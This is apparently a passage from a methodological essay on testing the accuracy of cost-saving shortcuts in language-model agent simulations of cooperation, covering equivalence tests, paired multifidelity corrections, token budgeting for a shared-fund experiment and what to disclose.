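The next step is to repeat full-fidelity runs without changing anything, because even a coding agent at temperature zero gives varying results. In *WatchPoint* (2026), two sets of first attempts that should have been identical differed on 113 of 980 tasks.

Repeats from the same run can make results look less noisy than they are. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) ran a language-model-guided search eight times from the same seed and starting samples, and 23 of 120 tasks had different outcomes across the runs. Averaging three replicas within a run lowered the standard error only from 1.86 to 1.71 solved tasks, because the replicas shared most of their error. A designer should therefore spread repeated simulations over several days instead of launching them in one batch.

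Three repeats give only a rough idea of the noise. If they have a standard deviation of 10 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 63. With 12 repeats, that range narrows to 7 to 17.

The shortcut needs its own repeated runs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) measured noise from three runs of each unmodified agent, then judged 15 modified versions from one run each. This works only if the modifications leave the noise unchanged, an assumption the paper checked. A surrogate that always picks the most likely action would violate that assumption.

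Running several starting societies at least twice each also helps, because it separates chance from real differences between societies. Suppose cooperation rates have a standard deviation of 0.20 across full runs of different societies, but only 0.07 across repeats of the same one. Two different societies then differ by 23 percentage points on average, and two repeats of the same society differ by 8, which is the noise floor.

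### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

Suppose the designer compares 12 full runs with 12 shortcut runs, each of a different society. The average cooperation rate is 8 points higher in the shortcut runs, with a standard error of 8.2 points for the difference. The 90% confidence interval runs from −6 to 22 points, so the shortcut could be adding 20 points to the cooperation rate. However, an ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.34, and a paper might report that the shortcut made no significant difference.

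An ordinary statistical test starts from the assumption that the shortcut and the full-fidelity version are the same, and a small or noisy experiment can't refute it. Robinson and Froese (2004), in *Model validation using equivalence tests*, point out that such a test is more likely to approve a model when it has little power to detect errors. A shortcut is therefore more likely to pass when its designer does less validation.

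An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual version, which uses two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a difference above the upper tolerance, and the other checks for a difference below the lower one. The designer can claim equivalence only if both tests rule out such a difference. At the usual 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the tolerance. The example fails this test with a tolerance of 10 points either way.

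Passing can take many runs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the tolerance, a shortcut with no error at all has an 80% chance of passing with about

17σ²/Δ² runs per version.

With σ = 0.20 and Δ = 0.10, the test requires 69 runs of each version. If the shortcut has a true error of 5 points, the test requires about 200 runs of each, even though that error is within the tolerance. Starting both versions from the same societies requires far fewer runs. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, about ten pairs are enough for a shortcut with no error.

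Overlapping confidence intervals are weak evidence of agreement for the same reason. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) ran a simulated technology forum 30 times for 30 simulated days and compared it with 30 periods from the real forum. The 99% intervals overlapped for the numbers of users and new posts, but simulated threads were longer and more toxic than real ones. Thirty runs is far better than usual practice, but with 30 observations on each side, the 99% intervals can overlap even when the two averages are a standard deviation apart.

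*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* simulated an online echo chamber and found no significant effect from changing how much agents remembered or how often they were active, the settings that memory caps and selective invocation alter. The same design did detect a rise from 0.247 to 0.277 in how strongly agents with similar views clustered when their feeds grew from 5 to 10 posts. An effect of memory much larger than that is therefore unlikely in this simulation. But the simulation lasted 15 rounds and kept every agent's opinion fixed, so memory had little opportunity to affect the results.

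### One shortcut at a time, then all together

Once the tolerance and noise floor are known, the designer adds each shortcut separately to the full-fidelity version, then runs all of them together. With four shortcuts, this takes six versions including the baseline, compared with 16 for testing every combination. The joint test is necessary because the shortcuts' errors can cancel or compound.

Suppose monthly steps lower cooperation by 6 points, because retaliation comes later, and a rolling summary raises it by 5, because victims forget betrayals. Together, the two shortcuts might lower it by only 1 point and pass the test easily. But in societies with an amnesty, agents forgive betrayals anyway, so forgetting them would change little and the 6-point error would reappear. A researcher might then conclude that amnesties reduce cooperation.

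Errors from separate shortcuts can compound, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, retaliation has to come within six weeks to deter defection. A four-week time step meets this limit, and so does a trigger that wakes the victim three weeks late. Together they can delay retaliation by seven weeks, which is too long to sustain the cooperative equilibrium.

If the error from using all the shortcuts together differs from the sum of their separate errors by more than the noise, the designer can remove one shortcut at a time from the combined version to find which pair interacts. These runs take less compute than runs with a single shortcut because most of the shortcuts stay in place.

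### Averages, spread and breakdown times

A shortcut and a full-fidelity simulation can have the same average cooperation rate even when their societies behave differently over time. In a ten-year run, one might have half its societies cooperate throughout and the other half never cooperate, while the other might have every society cooperate for five years and then stop. Both average 50%, but only the second shows institutional decay.

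Comparisons between language models and people show that similar averages often hide other differences. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which hundreds of people had played with their neighbours in a network. They tried nine models and kept Llama 4, which best matched the human averages. On a regular grid of 625 players, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had with people. But cooperation rates varied less between individual players, with a standard deviation of 0.069 compared with 0.170 for people. The human and model cooperation rates over time had a correlation of 0.61, but the correlation between their round-to-round changes was only 0.28.

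Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players raised the second correlation to 0.47 but slightly increased the average error in each round. This is an improvement by correlation but not by average error, which is one more reason to choose the measure in advance.

The direction of change can be wrong too. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins tested GPT-4o agents against six findings from a human study of group contributions. An early version of the agents reproduced three of them, including higher contributions when players could gossip. It did not reproduce the decline in contributions over six rounds that people show without effective sanctions, so it would have been unsuitable for an experiment on that decline.

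Both studies compare models with people, so neither measures the accuracy of a shortcut. The same measures would work for comparing a shortcut with a full run: the spread between agents and between societies, the trend over time, and the size of changes from one step to the next.

Breakdown times need care because some societies are still cooperating when the run ends. Suppose 4 of 12 full runs collapse within 520 weeks, at week 300 on average, and 10 of 12 shortcut runs collapse, also at week 300 on average. Comparing only the societies that collapsed would make the two sets of runs appear to agree perfectly. Counting each survivor as lasting 520 weeks gives an average of 447 weeks of cooperation in the full runs and 337 with the shortcut. This average measures how long a society cooperates within the horizon, and it can be used in an equivalence test. The designer should also plot the share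 of societies still cooperating at each date.

With a dozen runs per version, a general test for a difference between two distributions is almost useless because it would typically detect only a gap of more than 55 percentage points in the share of runs below some value. Comparing a few chosen features, each with its own tolerance, gives a clearer answer.

Pairing each full run with a shortcut run also allows a stricter check than comparing averages. *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation* extends equivalence testing from averages to individual predictions. The designer can plot each full run's cooperation rate against that of its paired shortcut run. If the points show no pattern, the shortcut may give the right average without identifying which societies cooperate.

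### Correcting the shortcut with paired runs

A shortcut that fails the equivalence test can still be useful if the designer knows how large its error is. Suppose 500 shortcut runs, each starting from a different society, have an average cooperation rate of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The designer then draws 12 more societies and runs each one twice, once with the shortcut and once in full. In these 12 pairs, the cooperation rate is on average 0.07 lower in the full run than in the shortcut run, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10.

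The 90% interval for that difference is about −12 to −2 points, so the shortcut fails a 10-point tolerance. The corrected estimate is

0.62 − 0.07 = 0.55,

and its standard error combines the uncertainty from both sets of runs:

√(0.20²/500 + 0.10²/12) = √(0.00008 + 0.00083) = 0.030.

If full runs also have a standard deviation of 0.20, the 12 full runs alone would give a standard error of 0.20/√12 = 0.058. Matching the corrected estimate's precision would take 44 full runs. The 500 shortcut runs alone have a standard error of only 0.009, but they estimate the mean under the shortcut, not the mean for full runs.

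The method comes from engineering, where a detailed simulation may be too slow to run often. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) describes using the results of fast models as control variates, which vary with the detailed model's result and so help estimate it more precisely. *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* (2026) explains that combining the models keeps the estimate centred on the detailed model's average and avoids the bias introduced by using a fast model alone.

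Statisticians reached the same formula in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), using a machine-learning model's predictions instead of shortcut runs and a few hand-labelled examples instead of full runs. Mani, Xu and colleagues trace it to earlier work in survey sampling in *No Free Lunch* (2025). Zheng and colleagues' audits apply the same kind of correction within a single run, with individual agents in place of whole societies.

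In the example, the 12 pairs account for 91% of the remaining variance, so more cheap runs would hardly help. They may even waste money. If a cheap run costs a twentieth of a full one, the whole design costs as much as 38 full runs, which would have given a standard error of 0.033 without any correction. Cutting the 500 cheap runs to 110 raises the standard error only to 0.035 and cuts the cost to that of 18 full runs. Those 18 alone would give 0.047. The best number of cheap runs per pair is

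(standard deviation of cheap runs ÷ standard deviation of differences) × √(cost of a pair ÷ cost of a cheap run),

or 2 × √21, about nine.

### When weak pairing removes the gain

The correction helps only if the results of paired runs are strongly correlated. If full and shortcut runs both have a standard deviation of 0.20 and their correlation is r, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20 × √(2(1 − r)). The example implies a correlation of 0.875. At a correlation of 0.5, the differences vary as much as the full runs themselves and the gain disappears. At zero, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.082, which is larger than the standard error from the full runs alone.

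In some simulations, using the same random seed for two runs can make their results correlated. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) compared two tax policies in a simulated economy of 100 households and found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 between runs with the same seed. The 95% interval for the change in wealth inequality was −0.097 to 0.018 without pairing and −0.052 to −0.027 with it. Trained policies determined the households' behavior, and the seed controlled all the randomness.

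In a society of language-model agents, matched seeds lose most of their effect once conversations diverge. Correlation within a pair then has to come from features that its runs share with each other but not with other pairs, such as the agents' personalities, their old debts and the dates of storms. If all 12 pairs start with the same society and schedule of events, pairing the runs has almost no benefit.

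The correction should be smaller when the correlation is weak. *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the contribution of the shortcut runs by a weight between 0 and 1, and estimates the best weight from the pairs. A weight of 0 ignores the shortcut runs, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. Mani and colleagues show that estimating the weight adds error, so the claim in *PPI++* that the result is never worse than using the full runs alone holds only for large samples. For normally distributed data, the method beats using the full runs alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. With 12 pairs, that threshold is 0.32.

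This version also tends to give confidence intervals that are too narrow. The usual remedy is to estimate the weight on one half of the pairs and apply it to the other half, which raises the required correlation to 0.5. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that its planning formulas become unreliable below 20 labelled samples, so a designer with 12 pairs should treat the calculated standard error as approximate.

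When a yes-or-no outcome is rare, a surrogate must predict it more accurately to be useful. According to *Prediction-Powered Inference*, if half of all cases have the outcome, the surrogate must be wrong less than 25% of the time to help. If a tenth do, it must be wrong less than about 9.5% of the time. If 10% of societies collapse, a surrogate that never predicts a collapse is wrong 10% of the time, which is over that limit.

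Rare outcomes cause a further problem if the shortcut can't produce them. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) cautions that a correction may not be enough when the cheap model lacks some mode of behaviour. Suppose 10% of full runs collapse and no shortcut runs do. There is a 28% chance that none of the 12 pairs includes a collapse, in which case the correction leaves the estimated collapse rate at zero.

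### No published test of compressed cooperation runs

A search of the preprint literature found no study that ran the same cooperation experiment with and without time compression and compared the outcomes. The search may have missed a paper, but this comparison is at least not a standard test in the field.

The nearest published comparison is Zheng and colleagues' test of prototype agents, which covers opinions over eight rounds. They compare the prototype version with a full run that uses the same language model and prompts, and they don't claim that either version behaves like real people. The final divergence of 0.094 with 10 million agents would be easier to judge beside the divergence between two full runs, since even a perfect shortcut would differ from a full run by about that much.

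Critics describe a wider lack of testing in social simulation. Tomašević and colleagues cite reviews finding that most studies rely on subjective judgements of believability and nearly all report a single run. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* argues that even the better validation work tests whether a simulation resembles the world, but rarely whether its conclusions hold after a reasonable change to the set-up. A shortcut is one such change, and a study that ran its baseline only once can't show how much the shortcut matters.

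One objection is that thorough audits cost more than small laboratories can afford. The paper's answer is that researchers can test the choices most likely to affect their claim and list the ones they left untested. That is reasonable advice for prompt wording, where each extra condition costs about as much as the original experiment, but comparing a time shortcut against a full-fidelity run costs far more than the experiment itself.

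### The baseline nobody can afford

Every test above requires full runs, but designers use shortcuts because they can't afford full runs. At the uncached prices estimated for Agentopia, twelve ten-year runs would cost about $710,000 on Claude Opus 5.5, and a team with that budget might prefer to run its experiment without the shortcut.

A full-fidelity baseline may take less compute than expected if societies collapse early and can't recover, because each run can end at the collapse. Societies that last require longer runs and more compute. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of language-model agents always exhausted their shared resource before step 250, so the researchers ran the 1,000-step version with people only.

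For those, a designer can run both versions for one simulated year instead of ten, which takes at most a tenth of the compute, and less if agents reread their full history. The results should include the error at several dates. If the shortcut is off by 1 point after three months, 2 after six and 4 after twelve, the error is growing in proportion to time and at that rate would reach 40 points after ten years. If it is off by 1, 1.5 and 1.6 points, the error may be levelling off. In either case, a one-year comparison would miss errors from a process that starts in year six.

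Under Itkin's error bound, when a simulation multiplies small differences by 1.05 at each step, the error in one step is informative about the final result for only about 20 steps, or less than two years if each step is a month.

Noise can also change with run length. Between the 10-round and 30-round runs in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, DeepSeek-R1's 95% margin grew from 7% to 10% of its total, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's shrank from 3% to 2%. The designer therefore can't reuse a short run's noise floor for a long run.

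A test with fewer agents can still cover the full horizon. Five agents need a twentieth of the calls that 100 do, and less than a twentieth of the tokens if they also read about one another. But five agents have only 20 one-way relationships, compared with 9,900 among 100. A small group has few strangers, little second-hand reputation and too few agents to form rival coalitions. A memory search that confuses agents with similar histories might work with five agents and fail with a hundred. A small test can also make a shortcut look worse than it would at full scale, because random errors that would average out in a large population remain visible.

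Designers can test a shortcut in short full-fidelity windows without reducing the population or the horizon. They save checkpoints throughout a long shortcut run, then continue from each one twice, once with the shortcut and once without it. Twenty windows of eight weeks require 160 weeks of full simulation, which is 31% of one ten-year run. Some windows should begin at random dates and others soon after conflicts. If the shortcut involves summaries, the full version needs each agent's raw log. Otherwise, it will start with the summarized memories that the test is supposed to check.

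Windows can test whether the shortcut handles the next eight weeks correctly, but only from situations that the shortcut itself produced. Zheng and colleagues divide their method's error into four parts. Three arise within the current round, from the choice of representatives, the limited audits and the copying of answers. The fourth arises because earlier errors have changed what agents read in their prompts. A window reveals errors of the first three kinds, but it starts from prompts that earlier errors have already changed.

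A short comparison window can also miss slow drift. If a shortcut raises cooperation by a tenth of a point each week, the error after eight weeks is only 0.8 points, which no affordable test would detect. If the error kept accumulating at that rate, it would reach 52 points in ten years.

With a cheap open-weight model, the designer can run complete baselines. Twelve ten-year runs on GLM would cost about $26,000 and would let the designer measure the shortcut's error over the whole horizon with every agent present. This approach assumes that the shortcut would affect the expensive model in the same way.

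*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* shows that this can fail badly. Writing the same strategic persona as a list instead of a paragraph lowered cooperation by 76 points with GPT-5.2. The gap was about as large with Claude Haiku 4.5, but it was 36 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 point with DeepSeek V3.2. A designer who had tested the change only on DeepSeek, the one open model of the four, would have concluded that it was harmless.

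Persona format isn't a shortcut in time, and memory format had much smaller effects in the same experiments, so a summary might carry over between models better than a persona does. The designer can check by running the same short windows with both models. If the shortcut shifts cooperation by 2 points with the cheap model and 15 with the expensive one, the full-length baseline on the cheap model is of little use. Similar shifts would make that baseline more credible, but only over the length of the windows. If the open model is itself the subject of the study, nothing has to transfer, but the designer learns nothing directly about stronger models.

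## Combining the techniques within one token budget

A single token budget usually has to cover both the experiment and the tests of its shortcuts. The design below divides 2 billion tokens between them. Its numbers are illustrative assumptions that a designer would replace with measurements from a pilot.

### The shared fund and its budget

Twenty agents each receive ten credits every weekday and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The program multiplies the fund and divides it equally, so each agent does best by keeping its credits while the others contribute. The experiment measures when contributions break down over 104 weeks.

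In a full-fidelity run, each agent makes ten calls a week, five to set its contributions and five to talk to others, at 20,000 tokens per call. For 20 agents over 104 weeks, this uses 20 × 104 × 10 × 20,000 = 416 million tokens. In a shortened run, a trigger reduces the calls to an average of four per agent each week. Without a call, an agent repeats its last contribution and says nothing. A hierarchical summary also cuts each call to 8,000 tokens, so the run uses about 67 million tokens, 6.25 times fewer.

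| Part | Tokens (millions) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 full run | 416 | Reveals errors that build up over two years |
| 4 full-fidelity windows of 26 weeks | 416 | Test the shortcuts at several dates |
| 12 shortened runs | 799 | Estimate when contributions break down |
| 20 shortened forks of 26 weeks | 333 | Provide comparisons for the windows |
| About 1,800 audit calls | 36 | Check individual decisions |

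With 500 output tokens per call and no caching, everything would cost about $490 on GPT-5.6 Luna or $9,500 on Claude Opus 5.5.

The design keeps daily steps because longer ones would delay the response to free-riding. It leaves out surrogates because 20 agents who remember one another have too many possible histories for a small training set to cover.

A breakdown begins in the first of four consecutive weeks in which agents contribute less than a quarter of their credits. If a run has no breakdown, we record its breakdown week as 105. *SODE* (2026) uses the same convention for ten-round matches, recording round 11 if nobody defects.

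The agents don't know when a run, window or fork will stop, because a known end invites defection in the final round. A known end also makes breakdowns hard to interpret. *Theory of Scene* (2026) extended GovSim to 120 rounds with a known end. Agents using the paper's method kept the fishery full until the final rounds and then emptied it, which was the best move by then. Agents using two other methods lost the fishery earlier. Both appear as drops on a survival curve, but only the earlier losses were failures of cooperation.

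### Why only one complete full run

The budget could instead cover four full runs. If the breakdown week has a standard deviation of 20 weeks between runs, four runs give a 95% interval of about 32 weeks either side of the average. Twelve shortened runs narrow this to 13 weeks, although the interval doesn't account for error from the shortcuts.

Such a large spread is plausible. Hansen and colleagues ran the competitive version of the Energy Society with five random seeds, and one agent stayed active for an average of 14 of the 30 rounds, with a standard deviation of 9.5. Survival times generally varied more when the researchers removed the agents' memory, so shortened runs may not have the same spread as full ones.

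Another option is to buy several full runs and use paired correction. Gruber, Gunzburger and colleagues (2022), in *A Multifidelity Monte Carlo Method for Realistic Computational Budgets*, give a formula for dividing the budget. If a shortened run is k times cheaper and its result has a correlation of r with that of a paired full run, the best number of shortened runs per full run is

√[k × r²/(1 − r²)].

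Shortened runs are worth including only if r exceeds 2√k/(k + 1), which is 0.69 here. If they used half as many tokens as full runs, r would have to exceed 0.94. At r = 0.9, the formula gives about five shortened runs per full run. The budget would then cover three full runs and 11 shortened ones, with a standard error of 7.4 weeks, compared with 10 weeks for four full runs alone.

A designer who knows from earlier experiments that r is about 0.9 should choose that division. Three pairs are too few to estimate r without such evidence, and they can't show which decisions the shortcuts changed. The design therefore uses its full-fidelity tokens mainly to test the shortcuts. The single full run starts with the same agents as one of the shortened runs, but it can't support a correction by itself.

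A different question could also justify a different division of the budget. Shorter runs may be enough to find out which of several models cooperates best. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, the ranking after 20 rounds mostly held at 10 and 30. Twelve runs are too few to estimate how often a rare event happens, because there is a 54% chance that none of them will show an early collapse that happens in 5% of societies.

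### Where the windows and forks begin

Each of the four windows starts from a checkpoint in a different shortened run, so that they don't all share the same past. Two start at random dates. The other two start 13 weeks before contributions broke down in the parent run, or at week 78 if a later start would take the window past the horizon. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) describes a similar approach in engineering, which uses models that need little compute to locate the conditions that lead to failure, then concentrates the compute-intensive model on those conditions.

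Five shortened forks start from the same checkpoint as each window, so each society has six continuations, one run in full and five with the shortcuts. The forks also show whether a breakdown was already likely at that date.

Eight windows of 13 weeks, each with five forks of the same length, would use the same number of tokens. They would be better for detecting errors that appear quickly, such as a trigger that misses insults, while the longer windows are better for detecting errors that take months to affect contributions.

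About 1,200 of the audits check skipped contributions, 100 from each shortened run. The other 600 rerun contribution decisions the model did make, but with the original log in place of the summary. If the answers in this second group differ systematically from the original decisions, the summary caused the difference, because no trigger was involved.

### When to discard the shortened runs

The designer should fix the criteria before the first run. In this example, any one of three results would rule out the shortened runs:

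- In at least three of the four windows, the full continuation has the lowest average contributions of the six, or in at least three it has the highest.
- The full run breaks down earlier than all 12 shortened runs, and the full continuation has the lowest contributions in at least two windows. The same applies if it breaks down later than all 12 and has the highest contributions in at least two.
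- In the audits of skipped contributions, the model's average choice differs from the repeated contribution by more than 5 percentage points.

If the shortcuts changed nothing, each full continuation would have a one in six chance of being the lowest. The first result would occur about 3% of the time, and either of the first two results would occur about 5% of the time. The second criterion includes the windows because the full run would fall outside the range of the 12 shortened runs by chance up to 15% of the time.

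These tests can miss substantial errors. Suppose average contributions vary between forks of the same society with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The first criterion would detect a constant error of 10 points about three-quarters of the time, but one of 5 points only a quarter of the time. The audits are more sensitive to small errors in single decisions. If the gap between the model's choice and the default has a standard deviation of 30 points, 1,200 independent audits give a standard error of 0.9 points. Audits from the same run share a history, so the real uncertainty is larger.

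The audit card in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* separates conditions that belong to the phenomenon from implementation choices. If the breakdown date changes with the size of the fund, that limits where the finding applies, but if it changes with the summary length, the finding is "implementation-sensitive". Even if the shortened runs pass all three tests here, the verdict on errors smaller than about 10 points should still be "inconclusive".

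The designer can save tokens by testing the shortcuts early. The full run, four shortened runs, the windows and the forks use about 1.43 billion tokens. If the shortcuts fail the first criterion at that stage, the designer can use the remaining 570 million for a second full run instead of eight more shortened ones. Two full runs are too few to estimate precisely when a breakdown typically happens, but they avoid the error that the shortcuts introduce.

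### How shortcuts affect one another

Several shortcuts in this design could delay a breakdown. Agents repeat three of their five weekly contributions on average, so on a typical day 12 of the 20 agents make no decision. In the ten-round investment game in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), contributions usually declined from about 55%. Making 10% of the group "anchoring agents", meant to stabilise cooperation, stopped the decline. Agents that keep repeating generous early contributions could have the same effect in the fund.

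Shorter memories may add to the delay. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied the history that agents saw from 0 to 80 rounds in four repeated games, including a public goods game, and reports that longer recall reduces cooperation. If this holds for the fund, the trigger and the summary both delay breakdown, so the full run should break down before the shortened ones.

**Forks and summaries.** If a summary wrongly describes Ben as a free-rider, all five forks from that checkpoint start with the same false memory. The group may punish him in all five, but that agreement doesn't make the accusation true. Telling agents to ignore doubtful notes may not help. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of preferences, such as impatience or cost-consciousness, that didn't apply to the current task. These memories worsened the agents' tool settings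 in 38% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. Neither prompts nor relevance filters fully solved the problem.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* recommends regularly reconciling the working memory with a log that nobody can change. In the visual puzzles tested by Zhang and colleagues, letting a model remove notes as well as add them raised its accuracy from 50% to 64%. The fund's harness should therefore delete whole entries to stay within 8,000 tokens, and keep the log so that it can restore them.

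**Windows and past errors.** Suppose the trigger misses an insult in week 30 that would have started a feud. A window starting at week 52 and its five forks then all begin in a society without the feud, so their results can match perfectly and still miss the main cause of breakdown. Only the full run could contain that feud. The designer can look for such gaps by comparing the full run with the shortened runs at week 52, for example in the number of unresolved disputes. With only one full run, a difference is a reason to investigate but not proof of an error.

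**Triggers and late behaviour.** A trigger that works well in the first ten weeks may miss important behaviour in the second year. In *Social Catalysts*, GPT-4.1 began with the highest contributions and had the steepest decline, so its early behaviour was a poor guide to its later behaviour. In *Theory of Scene*, agents that harvested almost exactly the sustainable amount could destroy the resource in a single round. A trigger based on falling contributions would not fire before such a collapse.

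Agents' behaviour late in a run can also push the experiment over budget. If conflict raises the number of calls from four to eight per agent-week in the last 26 weeks, a shortened run uses 83 million tokens instead of 67 million, and 12 runs exceed their allocation by 200 million. Running fewer societies is better than capping the calls, because a cap would replace the model with the default during the breakdown.

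A fork may test a new rule, such as a fine for free-riding, but agents can't respond to it until a trigger wakes them. *WhatIf* sends affected agents back into discussion when a user changes a public announcement. Without a similar step, the fund's agents would repeat their old contributions and the fine would seem to have no effect.

**Surrogates and summaries.** Surrogates trained on runs with summarised histories may learn the summariser's errors as if they were the agents' preferences. Suppose agents cut their contributions by 20 points when they remember free-riding, but the summary omits half of the incidents. A surrogate fitted to the complete log and the agents' actual choices would learn an average cut of only 10 points, so it would underreact even with a perfect record of events. Testing it on other decisions from the summarised runs wouldn't reveal the problem, because those agents'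 summaries also omitted half of the incidents. The training decisions should come from agents whose prompts contain the original log.

### What to disclose

Readers can judge these interactions only if authors describe the shortcuts precisely. *ODD+LLM* reviewed 28 published simulations and found that none fully specified its main model call or the token limit for its prompts, and 93% didn't report how often the program failed to interpret the model's answer. One person coded the papers, so the percentages are approximate.

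The same study rebuilt a naming game and found that the prompt's framing greatly affected the result. When the prompt asked the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer, 35% of runs settled on a particular name, compared with all 20 runs when the prompt addressed the model as the player.

A report on the shared fund should include:

- **Length:** simulated time, decisions per agent, elapsed time, and tokens by category.
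- **Model and software:** the exact model version, its settings, the dates of the runs, and the version of any agent framework.
- **Prompts and memory:** the full text of the prompts, the token limit, the order in which the harness removes material, and the rules and model used for summaries.
- **Triggers:** every condition that wakes an agent, the data used to choose it, and the default action.
- **Who decided:** the share of actions from the model, the default, and the fallback after a failed answer, reported separately for quiet periods and breakdowns. Hansen and colleagues, for example, report about three errors per run.
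- **Runs:** the number of full and shortened runs, windows and forks, including abandoned ones, with the parent and starting date of each fork and window.
- **Outcome:** the definition of a breakdown, the treatment of runs without one, and what agents knew about the end.
- **Tests:** the tolerance, the criteria for discarding the shortened runs, the date the designer fixed them, and every result.
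- **Results by method:** the breakdown dates from full and shortened runs separately, before any correction.
- **Untested choices:** the shortcuts, models and population sizes that the experiment didn't vary.
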